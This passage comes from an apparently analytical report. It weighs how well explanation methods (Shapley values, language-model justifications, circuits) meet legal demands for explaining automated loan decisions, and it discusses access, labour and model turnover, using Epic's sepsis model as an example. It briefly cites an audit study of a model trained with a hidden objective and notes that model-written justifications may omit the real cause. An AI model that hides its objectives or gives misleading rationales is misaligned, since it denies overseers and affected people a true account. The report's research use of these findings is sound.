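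Shapley values could show which data contributed to a score, if the bank explains the comparison they are based on, but an applicant could not rely on them as advice. A written justification from a language model would be easy to understand. However, it may leave out what caused the decision, and the Court asked for the principles *actually* applied. Circuits and formal proofs can be accurate, but few applicants could understand them, and nobody can yet produce them for a large model's decision about a loan.

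Meeting the first part of Article 86 mostly requires keeping records. To explain the system's role, a bank needs to know whether an employee could overrule the score, how often this happens, and whether anyone considered doing so in this case. Analysing the network would not supply this information. Explaining the main elements of the decision would be much easier if the bank used a scoring rule simple enough to write down. The sepsis model shows that such a rule can still be inaccurate, so an explanation that satisfies the law does not show that the decision was good.

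### Access, labour and time

Many of the people who need answers cannot examine the model. Of the teams that looked for the hidden objective, only the one limited to sending prompts failed to find it, and most customers of AI companies have no more access than that. Hospitals could not inspect the formula of Epic's model either, but they could test it against their own patients' records. Under the ruling in C-203/22, an authority or court can see information that the affected person cannot, but it needs staff who can evaluate it.

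Even with full access, the work takes a lot of resources. Joshi and colleagues note that interventions on activations require many experiments, and often people to judge the outputs. Google DeepMind's team began with Gemini's chain of thought partly because activation-based methods were resource-intensive for such a large model. Testing a model's performance also takes labour, because someone has to define the outcome, collect the records and repeat the work at each site.

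Developers also replace models faster than researchers can study them. Spitzer and colleagues published their results on GPT-4 in April 2026, after developers had replaced it several times. A circuit found in one model may not exist in its successor, but researchers can reuse a set of test cases or a procedure for measuring calibration. Epic's second sepsis model had been available for almost four years before Wong and colleagues published the first validation of it across several health systems. Old models can also stay in use long after a study has found them inadequate. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.
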